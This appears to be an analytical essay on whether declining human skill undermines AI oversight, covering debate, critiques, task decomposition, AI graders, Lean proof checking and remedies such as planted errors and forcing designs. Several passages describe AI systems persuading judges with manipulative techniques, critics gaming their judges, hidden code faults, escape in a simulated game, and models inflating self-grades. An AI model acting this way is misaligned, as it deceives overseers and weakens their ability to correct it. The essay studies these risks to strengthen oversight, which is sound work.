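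A fall in user pushback therefore doesn't refute scalable oversight. A company can choose judges who know the subject, pay them to take their time, and give them one task at a time, since competing work encourages complacency. Reliance on AI could still affect these judges if they let an AI system judge for them, or if the company has to recruit them from a population with less practice.

Careful selection can make up for some lost practice. Suppose skill follows a bell curve and a company wants judges at least one standard deviation above today's average. About 16 percent of people qualify. If the average falls by half a standard deviation, only 7 percent do, and the company has to test more than twice as many applicants. If it wants people two standard deviations above today's average, the share falls from 2.3 to 0.6 percent. That would still leave about 6,000 people in a population of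 a million, but the loss could be serious in a field where only a few dozen people are good enough today.

Paid judges may also trust the AI too much for reasons unrelated to their skill. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Confirmation bias* that even highly trained judges may assume a system is very competent because somebody is paying them to evaluate it.

### Rating answers and checking critiques

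Direct rating, in which a person scores an answer or picks the better of two, gives the judge the most to do. The judge has to understand the task, find any errors and decide how much they matter.

If judges become less accurate in general, the company needs more of them. Suppose each judge compares a right answer with a wrong one, and the judges make mistakes independently. If each picks the right answer 75 percent of the time, the majority of a panel of nine will be right 95 percent of the time. If each is right only 60 percent of the time, the panel needs about 65 people to be as accurate. Hiring that many is expensive, but the ratings still favour the right answer. But if most judges find the wrong answer more persuasive, extra ratings only make the company more certain of the wrong answer, and training then rewards persuasion, as it can when companies train on user approval.

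Critiques reduce the work a person must do to judge an answer. An AI model lists possible flaws, and the person decides whether each one is real. This suits people who would recognise an error but wouldn't look for it. A shop owner who reads "96 plus a fifth of 96 is 115.20, not 120" can confirm the mistake in seconds.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the critic flags 160 of the wrong ones and 160 of the right ones. A judge who is right about 90 percent of the flags in each group upholds 144 correct flags and 16 false ones, while a judge who is right about 70 percent upholds 112 and 48. The weaker judge lets more errors through and rejects more good answers, but still upholds more than twice as many correct flags as false ones. Neither judge hears about the 40 wrong answers the critic missed.

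A critic can also learn to exploit its judges. If the company rewards the critic whenever a judge upholds a complaint, and judges tend to uphold complaints that sound technical, the critic will learn to make technical-sounding complaints and leave out real flaws that are hard to explain.

The evidence on whether AI assistance improves human review is mixed. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people reviewing court filings in cases where the defendant hadn't responded. The assistant maintained or improved reviewers' precision on all seven legal requirements, and their recall (the share of relevant cases they found) on six. Reviewers sometimes relied on it too much, but they still caught most of its mistakes.

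Recchia and colleagues found less benefit. They gave 192 people difficult questions outside their expertise, along with a version of GPT-4 that answered about 75 percent of them correctly. Participants knew the model was usually but not always right. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. Reading the arguments didn't improve their overall accuracy, but it did help on the questions the model had got wrong.

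In a second experiment, participants researched the model's long answers online, and half also had guidance from the model on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. People who research a claim can easily find support for part of it and take that as support for the rest.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more hopeful result from Bowman and colleagues, who had found that people chatting with an unreliable model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly, perhaps because they talked longer about harder questions. People could also have achieved much of the overall gain by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise copying the model, without detecting any flaws in its reasoning.

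That strategy works only while people have knowledge that the model lacks. Recchia and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as models improve, and it would shrink faster if people also learned less.

### Choosing between two arguments

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than the truth when an opponent can expose it. The judge can rely on the debaters to find flaws, but has to recognise when one of them has found one.

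Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Some people read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, others questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

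| How people judged | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, judging alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single AI adviser, judging alone | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate improved people's accuracy by 16 percentage points, while a single adviser didn't improve it. But that gain overstates the benefit of debate. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, and the people who judged debates alone started below the 50 percent expected from guessing. If the debate had only confused them into guessing, their score would still have risen by almost nine points. They also finished only about nine points above the people with a single adviser, and with roughly 80 to 90 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance.

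Judges who rated their confidence after the debate at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74 percent of the time, compared with about 61 percent for all judges in the pooled data. A company could give more weight to confident judges, provided that AI help doesn't inflate their confidence the way it did in Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments.

Other studies suggest that debate helps most when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Carro and colleagues report that debate worked in earlier experiments where debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but that without this advantage it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges reached 70.1 percent accuracy on disputed factual claims after a debate, and every type of judge did better with a debate than with a single adviser.

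Debate can still work if judges become uniformly less accurate. As long as a judge picks the honest side more than half the time, a debater does better by telling the truth, so a fall in accuracy from 80 to 60 percent weakens the incentive to be honest but doesn't reverse it. Extra rounds can also help. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an AI judge that the researchers had deliberately weakened did nearly as well as the normal judge once one debater got an extra rebuttal.

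Judges who respond to style can reverse the incentive. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect, using the same evidence. In most debates, the researchers had one side use a persuasive technique:

- repeating a point it had planted early on
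- arguing at greater length
- using professional-sounding jargon
- using fallacies, such as a false choice between two options

Together, these techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right (95 percent interval, 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to show that any one technique worked alone. Judges earned a bonus for identifying the culprit, so they had a reason to resist the techniques. If judges normally picked the right side 57.6 percent of the time, as in Carro and colleagues' debates, and the dishonest side gained 8.6 points, the honest side would win 49 percent of the time, slightly less often than the dishonest side.

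But this may exaggerate the danger. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI models towards the manipulated side and moved none the other way, so they tested techniques that had already worked on an AI judge. Also, only one side used a technique in each debate, whereas in real training both sides could learn the same techniques, which might cancel out. The selection method is a little worrying, though, because an AI system could use it to find out what will persuade people without testing any arguments on them.

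### Judging parts and giving imperfect labels

Another approach divides a task into parts that a person can judge. An accountant might check a tax return's sales figures, tax rates, exemptions and final sum separately. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites evidence that models learn mathematical reasoning better from feedback on each step than from feedback on the final answer alone.

Even a small loss of accuracy can matter a lot when a result depends on many parts. A judge who is right about each part 95 percent of the time will be right about all of ten parts about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 90 percent per part, the figure falls to 35 percent. If three independent judges voted on each part, these figures would rise to about 93 percent and 75 percent.

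Someone also has to judge whether the parts cover the whole task and fit together. If nobody asks whether any items are exempt from sales tax, every part of the owner's return may pass review even though the total is wrong. An AI system that chooses how to divide the work could leave out the question it would fail. If judges prefer tidy divisions, training could encourage such omissions even when every judgement about a part is correct.

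Weak-to-strong training requires less of people. A weaker supervisor labels examples, and a stronger model learns from the labels. Researchers hope the model will learn the rule the supervisor was trying to follow and become more accurate than the supervisor. This requires people's labels to be right often enough and their errors not to follow a pattern.

Suppose the shop's apprentice labels 1,000 tax calculations and gets 300 wrong through random slips. The correct rule, dividing by 1.2, agrees with the other 700 labels. No simple wrong rule is likely to agree with as many, so the model will probably learn to divide by 1.2. If the apprentice becomes more careless and gets 400 wrong, the correct rule still agrees with 600 labels.

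Now suppose the apprentice handles 700 items correctly but always subtracts 20 percent from the price of the 300 kitchen items. A model that copies this habit matches all 1,000 labels, while a model that follows the correct rule matches only 700, so training favours the mistake. An apprentice who learned the wrong method from a chatbot would make this kind of consistent error, and so would everyone else who learned it there.

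### Why extra judges don't repair a shared mistake

A majority vote corrects a judge's mistake only if most of the other judges don't make it too. The next table compares panels in three situations. In the first two, judges make independent mistakes and every question is equally hard. In the third, each judge is also right 70 percent of the time on average, but the questions vary in difficulty. Three quarters are easy, and judges get 90 percent of them right. The rest have a very persuasive wrong answer, and judges get only 10 percent of them right.

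| Judges on the panel | Each 70% accurate, independent errors | Each 60% accurate, independent errors | Each 70% accurate, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 65% | 74% |
| 9 | 90% | 73% | 75% |
| 25 | 98% | 85% | 75% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 98% | 75% |

Judges whose accuracy has fallen to 60 percent can still be useful in large enough numbers if their errors are independent. When judges share errors, no panel does better than 75 percent, because the majority is almost always wrong about the persuasive questions. Voting makes those answers worse, since a single judge gets one in ten right and a panel of nine gets fewer than one in a thousand. A company that measured only individual judges' accuracy could not tell whether their errors were shared.

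The 25 percent in the example would probably not stay fixed during training either. If the panel's verdict sets the reward, training could make persuasive wrong answers more common, even if the judges stayed the same.

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, voting may have added little. After a debate, the majority was right 62.5 percent of the time, and individual judges in the pooled data were right about 61 percent of the time, so most of the improvement came from the debate. If the judges' errors had been independent, majority votes in groups of three should have been right about 67 percent of the time. There were only about 70 groups, too few to tell whether shared errors explain the shortfall. Discussion after the debate didn't help either, as the groups that tried it went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent.

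Panels of AI judges showed clearer signs of shared errors. For these tests, Carro and colleagues wrote either a true or a false belief about the topic into each judge's instructions. Expanding panels from three judges to seven produced no clear gain. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a question, a judge that was the only one with the correct answer abandoned it 25.8 percent of the time, while a judge that was the only one with the wrong answer corrected it just 17.7 percent of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models improved from 58.3 to 64.3 percent after discussion, while panels of seven copies of the same model got slightly worse.

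This suggests that a company should look for judges who make different mistakes, even if some of them are less accurate. Reliance on AI could make such judges harder to find. People who all learned bookkeeping from the same chatbot may share more blind spots than bookkeepers trained at different firms.

### When the AI is much more capable than its overseer

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of successful oversight changes with the gap in ability. Their overseers were AI models, not people. The researchers used Elo ratings, a system best known from chess in which the gap between two ratings gives the chance of winning. If the overseer's rating in a game is *d* points below its opponent's, the overseer wins with probability

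1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

An overseer with an equal rating wins half the time. One rated 100 points lower wins 36 percent of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9 percent of the time.

Engels and colleagues had many models play four games against each other. They then estimated how a model's rating in each game depended on its general ability, measured by public ratings from a website where people compare chatbots. The table gives their estimates for an overseer with a general rating 400 points below that of the AI it oversees.

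| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that the AI has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

At this gap, the overseer's judgement adds almost nothing in debate. Debate looks much safer than the other games mainly because a judge who tosses a coin succeeds 50 percent of the time.

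The games also differed in who benefited from greater ability. In debates on one set of questions, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped attackers more than it helped overseers. More capable attackers won more often mainly because they were more likely to write a fault that worked, and they were no better at hiding it.

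If these ratings applied to people, a 100-point loss in human skill would weaken oversight as much as a 100-point gain by the AI. AI systems have been improving so quickly that their progress will probably widen the gap far more than the decline in human skill does. A method that works only while people stay as skilled as they are now would soon fail even if their skills didn't decline.

The estimates already assume the best available remedy, which is to oversee in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so if each of three stages has a 90 percent chance of success, the overall chance is 73 percent. If people carry out the first stage and their chance falls to 70 percent, the overall chance drops to 57 percent. People would do only a small part of the work, but all the later stages depend on it. Engels and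 colleagues point out that in real oversight, errors may also carry over from one stage to the next, which the calculation doesn't include. For example, a mistake that people share could carry over if the first model learns it.

Their attackers were also ordinary models instructed to cheat, and the games were simple, so the percentages aren't forecasts. But the general pattern fits a 2024 study, described in *The Oversight Game*, in which weaker AI models could judge stronger ones in some settings but failed when the gap was too large.

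### Handing the checking to machines

One counterargument is that human skill will matter less each year because machines are taking over the checking. The best support for this comes from mathematics, where fatigue and a confident tone don't affect the results of the proof checker Lean. About 45 percent of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the mathematics blog Xena. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error did not.

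Lean can greatly reduce the human work. Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. The proof is 13 million lines long, too many for anyone to check by reading. But the theorem takes only a couple of lines to state, and a mathematician who knows Lean can check those.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. Xena gives a version of Fermat's theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number. Setting *a*, *b* and *c* to 0 gives 0 + 0 = 0, which is a counterexample. People would discover this mistake, because a false statement should have no valid proof. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it.

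The shop owner could run into the same problem if a chatbot proved that its program always takes exactly 20 percent off each price. The proof would be valid, but an item sold at 120 would still come out at 96. The owner would have to notice that the chatbot had proved the wrong thing, which takes the same understanding of sales tax as noticing the wrong price.

For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, so a reader who assumed it did would be making their own mistake.

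Some statements are also very long. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's trusted library. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on definitions in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of those definitions carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that an AI system proved it, since a badly wrong version would probably be false.

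With proof checkers, people therefore rarely need to follow every step of a proof, but it matters more that they know exactly what a theorem should state. It isn't clear that they can keep the second skill without practising the first. Outside mathematics and some software, few tasks have a formal statement to check; nobody can specify in Lean, for example, what makes a good letter to an unhappy supplier.

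AI graders can evaluate such a letter, and they sometimes judge better than people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, AI judges with human-like personas reached up to 78.5 percent accuracy after a debate, about eight points more than the human judges. But Carro and colleagues found different effects in two models. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. A company would have to test each grader on the kind of work it will judge.

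When language models compare answers as graders, they also tend to prefer their own. It is hard to tell how much of this is bias, since a strong model's answer may be better. But even leading models can fall short of good human work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

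Self-grading may become even less reliable if the grades determine a model's reward. In *Does self-evaluation enable wireheading in language models?*, Africa and Ting tested this with two small models on three tasks. The models gave themselves much higher grades without a matching gain in accuracy. Using a different model as the grader removes the most direct incentive to inflate grades, but two models trained on similar data may still make the same mistakes.

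A company can have an AI grade answers and have people check only a sample of its verdicts. If the grader is wrong about 20 percent of the time, checking 400 randomly chosen verdicts by hand is enough to estimate its error rate to within about four percentage points. The grader can then mark millions of answers at little cost. But the company would be relying heavily on those 400 human judgements. If the checkers are convinced by the same wrong answers that the grader marks as correct, they will approve its mistakes, and the estimated error rate will be too low.

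## What could keep errors being caught

A company that checks a sample of an AI grader's verdicts and a shop owner who reads a price table both depend on a person noticing errors. Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty ways to help people do this, in six groups. They took most of these from earlier research and added a few of their own, but did not run any trials.

| Group | Example | What it mainly protects |
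|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own answer before seeing the AI's | Attention |
| Decision design | An agent finishes a unit of work and shows all its changes together | Attention |
| Behavioural monitoring | An employer plants known errors and counts how many people catch | Attention and the quality of feedback |
| Trainings and exercises | Staff regularly do the task without AI | Skill |
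| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks | Attention |
| Role design | The reviewer gains nothing from approving the output | Willingness to object |

### Committing to a view first

The shop owner could write down a price before tax and only then look at the chatbot's figure. Researchers call a design that requires this a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think before they can accept an answer.

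In the best-known test, reported in *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click to see it.

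| Design | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Found the right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced reliance on wrong advice by a quarter but barely changed overall accuracy. One AI suggestion in four was wrong, which implies that people did slightly worse when the AI was right, finding the ingredient about 67 percent of the time instead of 72. At those rates, forcing people to think would reduce overall accuracy if the AI were wrong less than about one time in five. That threshold is very uncertain, because the five-point drop could be due to chance. Still, forcing designs seem to suit tasks where errors are common or where missing an error does much more harm than doubting correct advice.

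The 48 percent figure combines all three designs, which didn't differ clearly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing mostly helps people who enjoy hard thinking. Reliance on wrong advice fell from 77 to 57 percent among those people and from 50 to 37 percent among the rest, though the second drop could be due to chance. But both groups improved by about the same amount at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, so the evidence that forcing widens the gap between them is weak.

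Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a 373-participant study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested questions about an AI's plan for a writing task. Some of the 214 participants had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. Three of the five tasks contained planted errors.

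People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts. They did significantly better than those who answered what-if questions, but not significantly better than those who got no questions. But in a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had less than half the odds of accurate feedback of the group that got no questions.

The adjusted model reverses the order of all four groups and the comparison between tasks with and without errors. The simplest explanation is that someone swapped the codes for right and wrong. If so, looking for assumptions multiplied the odds of accurate feedback by about 2.2, which would be good evidence for this remedy. Until the researchers resolve the contradiction, the study is weak evidence for or against the remedy.

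### Showing people where the AI may be wrong

A chatbot could tell the shop owner that it is only 60 percent sure about a tax exemption. Buçinca and colleagues tested a design that showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure, and found no clear improvement over showing the explanation alone. But in *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw confidence levels relied on the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Microsoft's review of about 50 papers (2024) found that stating uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure", and showing users the AI's criticism of its own answer both reduce overreliance.

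These displays can only help if they show lower confidence when the model is more likely to be wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that it is still hard to calculate reliable confidence levels for language models. A high confidence figure on a wrong answer about the exemption could make the owner less likely to check it.

According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. In one of these studies, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) found that people followed the AI less when an explanation made its mistake easier to see. Only 31 new participants took part in that comparison, but the result makes sense because people need little effort to spot an obvious mistake.

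Extra information may not help people catch an AI's errors unless it exposes them. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested interfaces that broke an AI's advice into parts based on different kinds of data. The AI was right 75 percent of the time. Across the interfaces, people rejected about 39 percent of the wrong advice and 28 percent of the right advice. Richer interfaces changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told right advice from wrong.

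Warnings are easier to add than a new interface. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, by Vicente and Matute, reports three experiments in a medical context that tested whether warnings protect people from an AI's biases. Telling people how often the AI was wrong worked better than telling them how often it was right, even though the two figures contain the same information.

Letting people experience errors in training has a narrower effect. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an automated alarm that also diagnosed faults. During training, the alarm missed faults for some people, while others only heard that failures might occur. Those who had experienced misses later overlooked fewer faults when the alarm stayed silent, but they were just as likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. This result fits the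 conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training doesn't prevent automation bias. Chatbot users usually face the equivalent of a wrong diagnosis, since the chatbot gives them a wrong answer instead of no answer.

### Planting known errors

Airports use planted errors every day. Software adds a fake gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener learns it was fake immediately after spotting it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

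Planted targets can also improve detection, at least in the laboratory. Becker and colleagues asked students to search for a T or an O among similar letters. In one experiment with 32 students, adding planted targets raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0 to 75.6 percent, which cut misses by about a quarter, without increasing false alarms. A further experiment suggested that planted targets work mainly by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone doesn't explain the benefit.

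But the students got better only at finding what the researchers had planted. In another experiment, when all the planted targets were the same letter, students found no more of the other letter. Eye tracking showed that planted targets drew the students' eyes towards similar shapes but didn't make them inspect more of the display, which may explain the result. If this carries over to AI, staff whose employer plants arithmetic slips will get better at noticing arithmetic slips but will still overlook a missing tax exemption. Another drawback was that planted displays made up a quarter of the students' work in that part of the experiment.

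Airport software shows screeners planted threats, but real threats are too rare to provide a good test of whether this helps screeners find them. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* gives reasons to expect a benefit, including the regular feedback that screeners would otherwise lack. Airports also combine planted threats with other measures, such as the European Union's 20-minute limit on each screening session. However, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* says little is known about how screeners' performance changes over time.

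Planted errors are still mostly a proposal for AI. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) suggests that organisations test whether staff, such as doctors, recognise mistakes in AI advice. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) calls for AI companies to plant flaws in the work of their internal AI agents and report how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. It cites airport screening and clinical laboratories, which must analyse samples whose results the regulator already knows. It says nobody has run or published such a test of the human reviewers at AI companies. The closest example is Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, but its participants were paid testers in a practice environment.

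Planted errors can show fairly quickly that a team is getting careless, but they are a poor basis for judging an individual because measuring one person's vigilance takes a long time. Suppose an employee reads 20 AI answers a day and one in 50 contains a planted error. The employee would need about 250 working days to encounter 100 planted errors, and the estimate of the share they catch would still be uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. A team of 50 would encounter 100 planted errors in a week.

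The employer also has to reveal every planted error before anyone acts on it, or wrong prices will end up in a real tax return. Pistillo and colleagues warn that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how much they normally catch. Mitchell and colleagues add that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the results to judge staff. If people's jobs depend on the results, they may learn to spot planted errors instead of real ones.

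### Practising without AI

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, much as aviation regulators advise pilots to keep flying by hand. An hour of extra attention can't replace this practice if the owner has forgotten how sales tax works.

Practice need not take much time. Suppose a price table takes the owner an hour by hand and five minutes with the chatbot. Doing one table in 20 by hand gives up about 5 percent of the time saved. If the owner makes that table before seeing the chatbot's version and then compares the two, they also commit to an answer before getting advice. The comparison gives an estimate of the chatbot's error rate that doesn't depend on which errors the owner happened to notice.

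The evidence is less clear on how much practice is enough. In the colonoscopy studies, unaided detection fell among doctors who alternated between aided and unaided work, while doctors who stopped using AI altogether showed no clear loss. Longer periods without AI might therefore work better than scattered days, but the two studies conflict and each covered a small group of doctors, so they are a weak basis for a schedule.

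The type of practice matters too. The airline pilots in the simulator study had more trouble with mental tasks than with hand-flying. By analogy, the owner would gain more from estimating what a price should be than from typing figures into a spreadsheet.

An apprentice who never learned the task needs to be taught it. The tutor in the Turkish school experiment is the best evidence that a chatbot can help learners practise without doing the work for them, but someone had to give it solutions and teachers' notes. Giving learners only part of an answer has had mixed results. Ghosh and colleagues cite work in which partial explanations reduced overreliance and sometimes helped people learn. *AI Watchdog* reports that partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but by less than complete solutions did.

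All of this evidence concerns how well people do a task, or how they respond to advice while it is available. To learn whether unaided practice helps people catch errors later, researchers would need a months-long trial like the one needed to test for skill loss, with regular unaided practice as the treatment.

### Getting more from the feedback

A company could give more weight to people who have shown that they can tell right answers from wrong ones. If a user objects to a share *h* of wrong answers and *f* of right ones, each objection multiplies the odds of an error by *h*/*f*. To combine independent objections, the company can add up their weights, which are

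log(*h*/*f*)

An expert whose objection multiplies the odds of an error by 12 therefore counts for about as much as 12 ordinary WildChat users, whose objections each multiply those odds by about 1.23. Someone who objects equally often to right and wrong answers gets a weight of zero.

The method's main weakness is that the company can estimate these rates only from questions whose answers it already knows. A user who does badly on general questions may still know better than anyone whether an item in their shop is exempt from tax. The company would therefore need separate weights for each subject, but most users would answer too few test questions to make those weights reliable.

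Anthropic's figures show how the approval audits that Mitchell and colleagues call for might work. Anthropic's testers approved about 83 percent of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 95 percent after 50 or more requests, while customers approve 97 percent of ordinary requests. At those rates, an approval lowers the odds that a command is dangerous by about 14 percent early in a session but only 2 percent late. The comparison is rough, but a company that found this pattern among its own users would have good reason to ignore late approvals in training.

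If a company asks users for a reason as well as a rating, it has something to check. When a user writes "The sum doesn't come back to 120", a program can confirm the error, while a thumbs-down could mean that the user disliked the tone. Reasons don't always help training, though, as Liu, Zhang and Choi's mixed results with complaints showed. A company would do better to use the reason to find and verify the error than to train directly on what the user asked for. Many users will also skip an extra question, so those who answer may be unusually careful or unusually annoyed.

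Expert panels can judge answers that ordinary users can't, and some companies already pay people to do this. But a panel only helps if the company acts on its concerns, and OpenAI overrode its expert testers' vague doubts about the GPT-4o update of April 2025. A rule that unexplained doubts from experts delay a release would have given those testers more influence, but it would also delay some harmless updates.

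### Objections to these remedies

One objection is that people will adapt to AI as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that search engines return pages for people to judge, whereas agents take actions and ask people to authorise them. They also cite users' accounts of losing focus and a study that found weaker brain connectivity while people wrote with a language model. The difference between search engines and agents is real, but the brain study offers little support, because weaker connectivity during an easier task doesn't show that anyone has lost an ability.

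People seem to adapt when they find out about their mistakes. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people who were paid and given immediate feedback rejected twice as much wrong advice as others did. But someone who files an incorrect tax return may not find out for a year, if ever. People may therefore adapt quickly to coding agents, whose errors often make a program crash, and much more slowly to bad advice.

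Better tools can help users catch errors, but the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim, made by some, that they will solve the problem. More information often fails, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found, but a tool that makes an error obvious can help even someone who isn't thinking very hard. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that better tools are the solution, but say that explanations depend on the same abilities that AI use weakens, and that no interface can deal with fatigue after long sessions. Software can at least reduce fatigue by asking for fewer approvals. Tools are weakest when an error depends on something only the user knows, such as an exemption that the software has no record of.

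The most ambitious objection is that AI will become so well aligned with what people want that nobody needs to watch it. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. The second point is weak, because a legal requirement doesn't show that oversight will remain useful. They argue more convincingly that if tired people prefer fluent, agreeable answers, training AI on those preferences can't make their oversight unnecessary.

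That reply doesn't apply to training on tasks with checkable results, which may well make AI reliable in some areas without relying on anyone's approval. Even then, someone has to establish that a system has become reliable before people stop checking it. This takes far less work than checking every answer, and a company could do it with a small group of skilled people if it keeps them in practice.

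### Why companies may not want them

In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people handled wrong advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least. They rated the forcing designs slightly more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They were also slightly less willing to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), though that difference could be due to chance. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes Louise David and colleagues' analysis of more than 100 studies, which found that people generally prefer to avoid mental effort.

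Even mild dislike matters to a company that judges its product by ratings or return visits. Users notice every pause, but not the mistakes the pauses prevent. A rival's chatbot that answers immediately will seem better, and its extra errors may harm the user's customers rather than the user. A chatbot that deliberately gives wrong answers to test people would be harder still to sell. Employers have more reason to accept pauses and tests, since they bear the consequences of their staff's mistakes.

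Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing designs only where they are likely to improve the final decision. A 30-second wait on each of 50 answers a day takes 25 minutes, while a wait on only the two riskiest takes one minute. People would accept the shorter wait much more readily, but the software would have to identify the risky answers, and it would miss errors in answers it had rated with high confidence.

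Anthropic's Claude Code has used some of the designs that Mitchell and colleagues list, including "action gating," which asks users to approve individual actions. Anthropic later made an automated check the default. This change removes an unpopular interruption that caught few errors, and it leaves users more attention for the agent's plans, which they reject far more often than individual actions.
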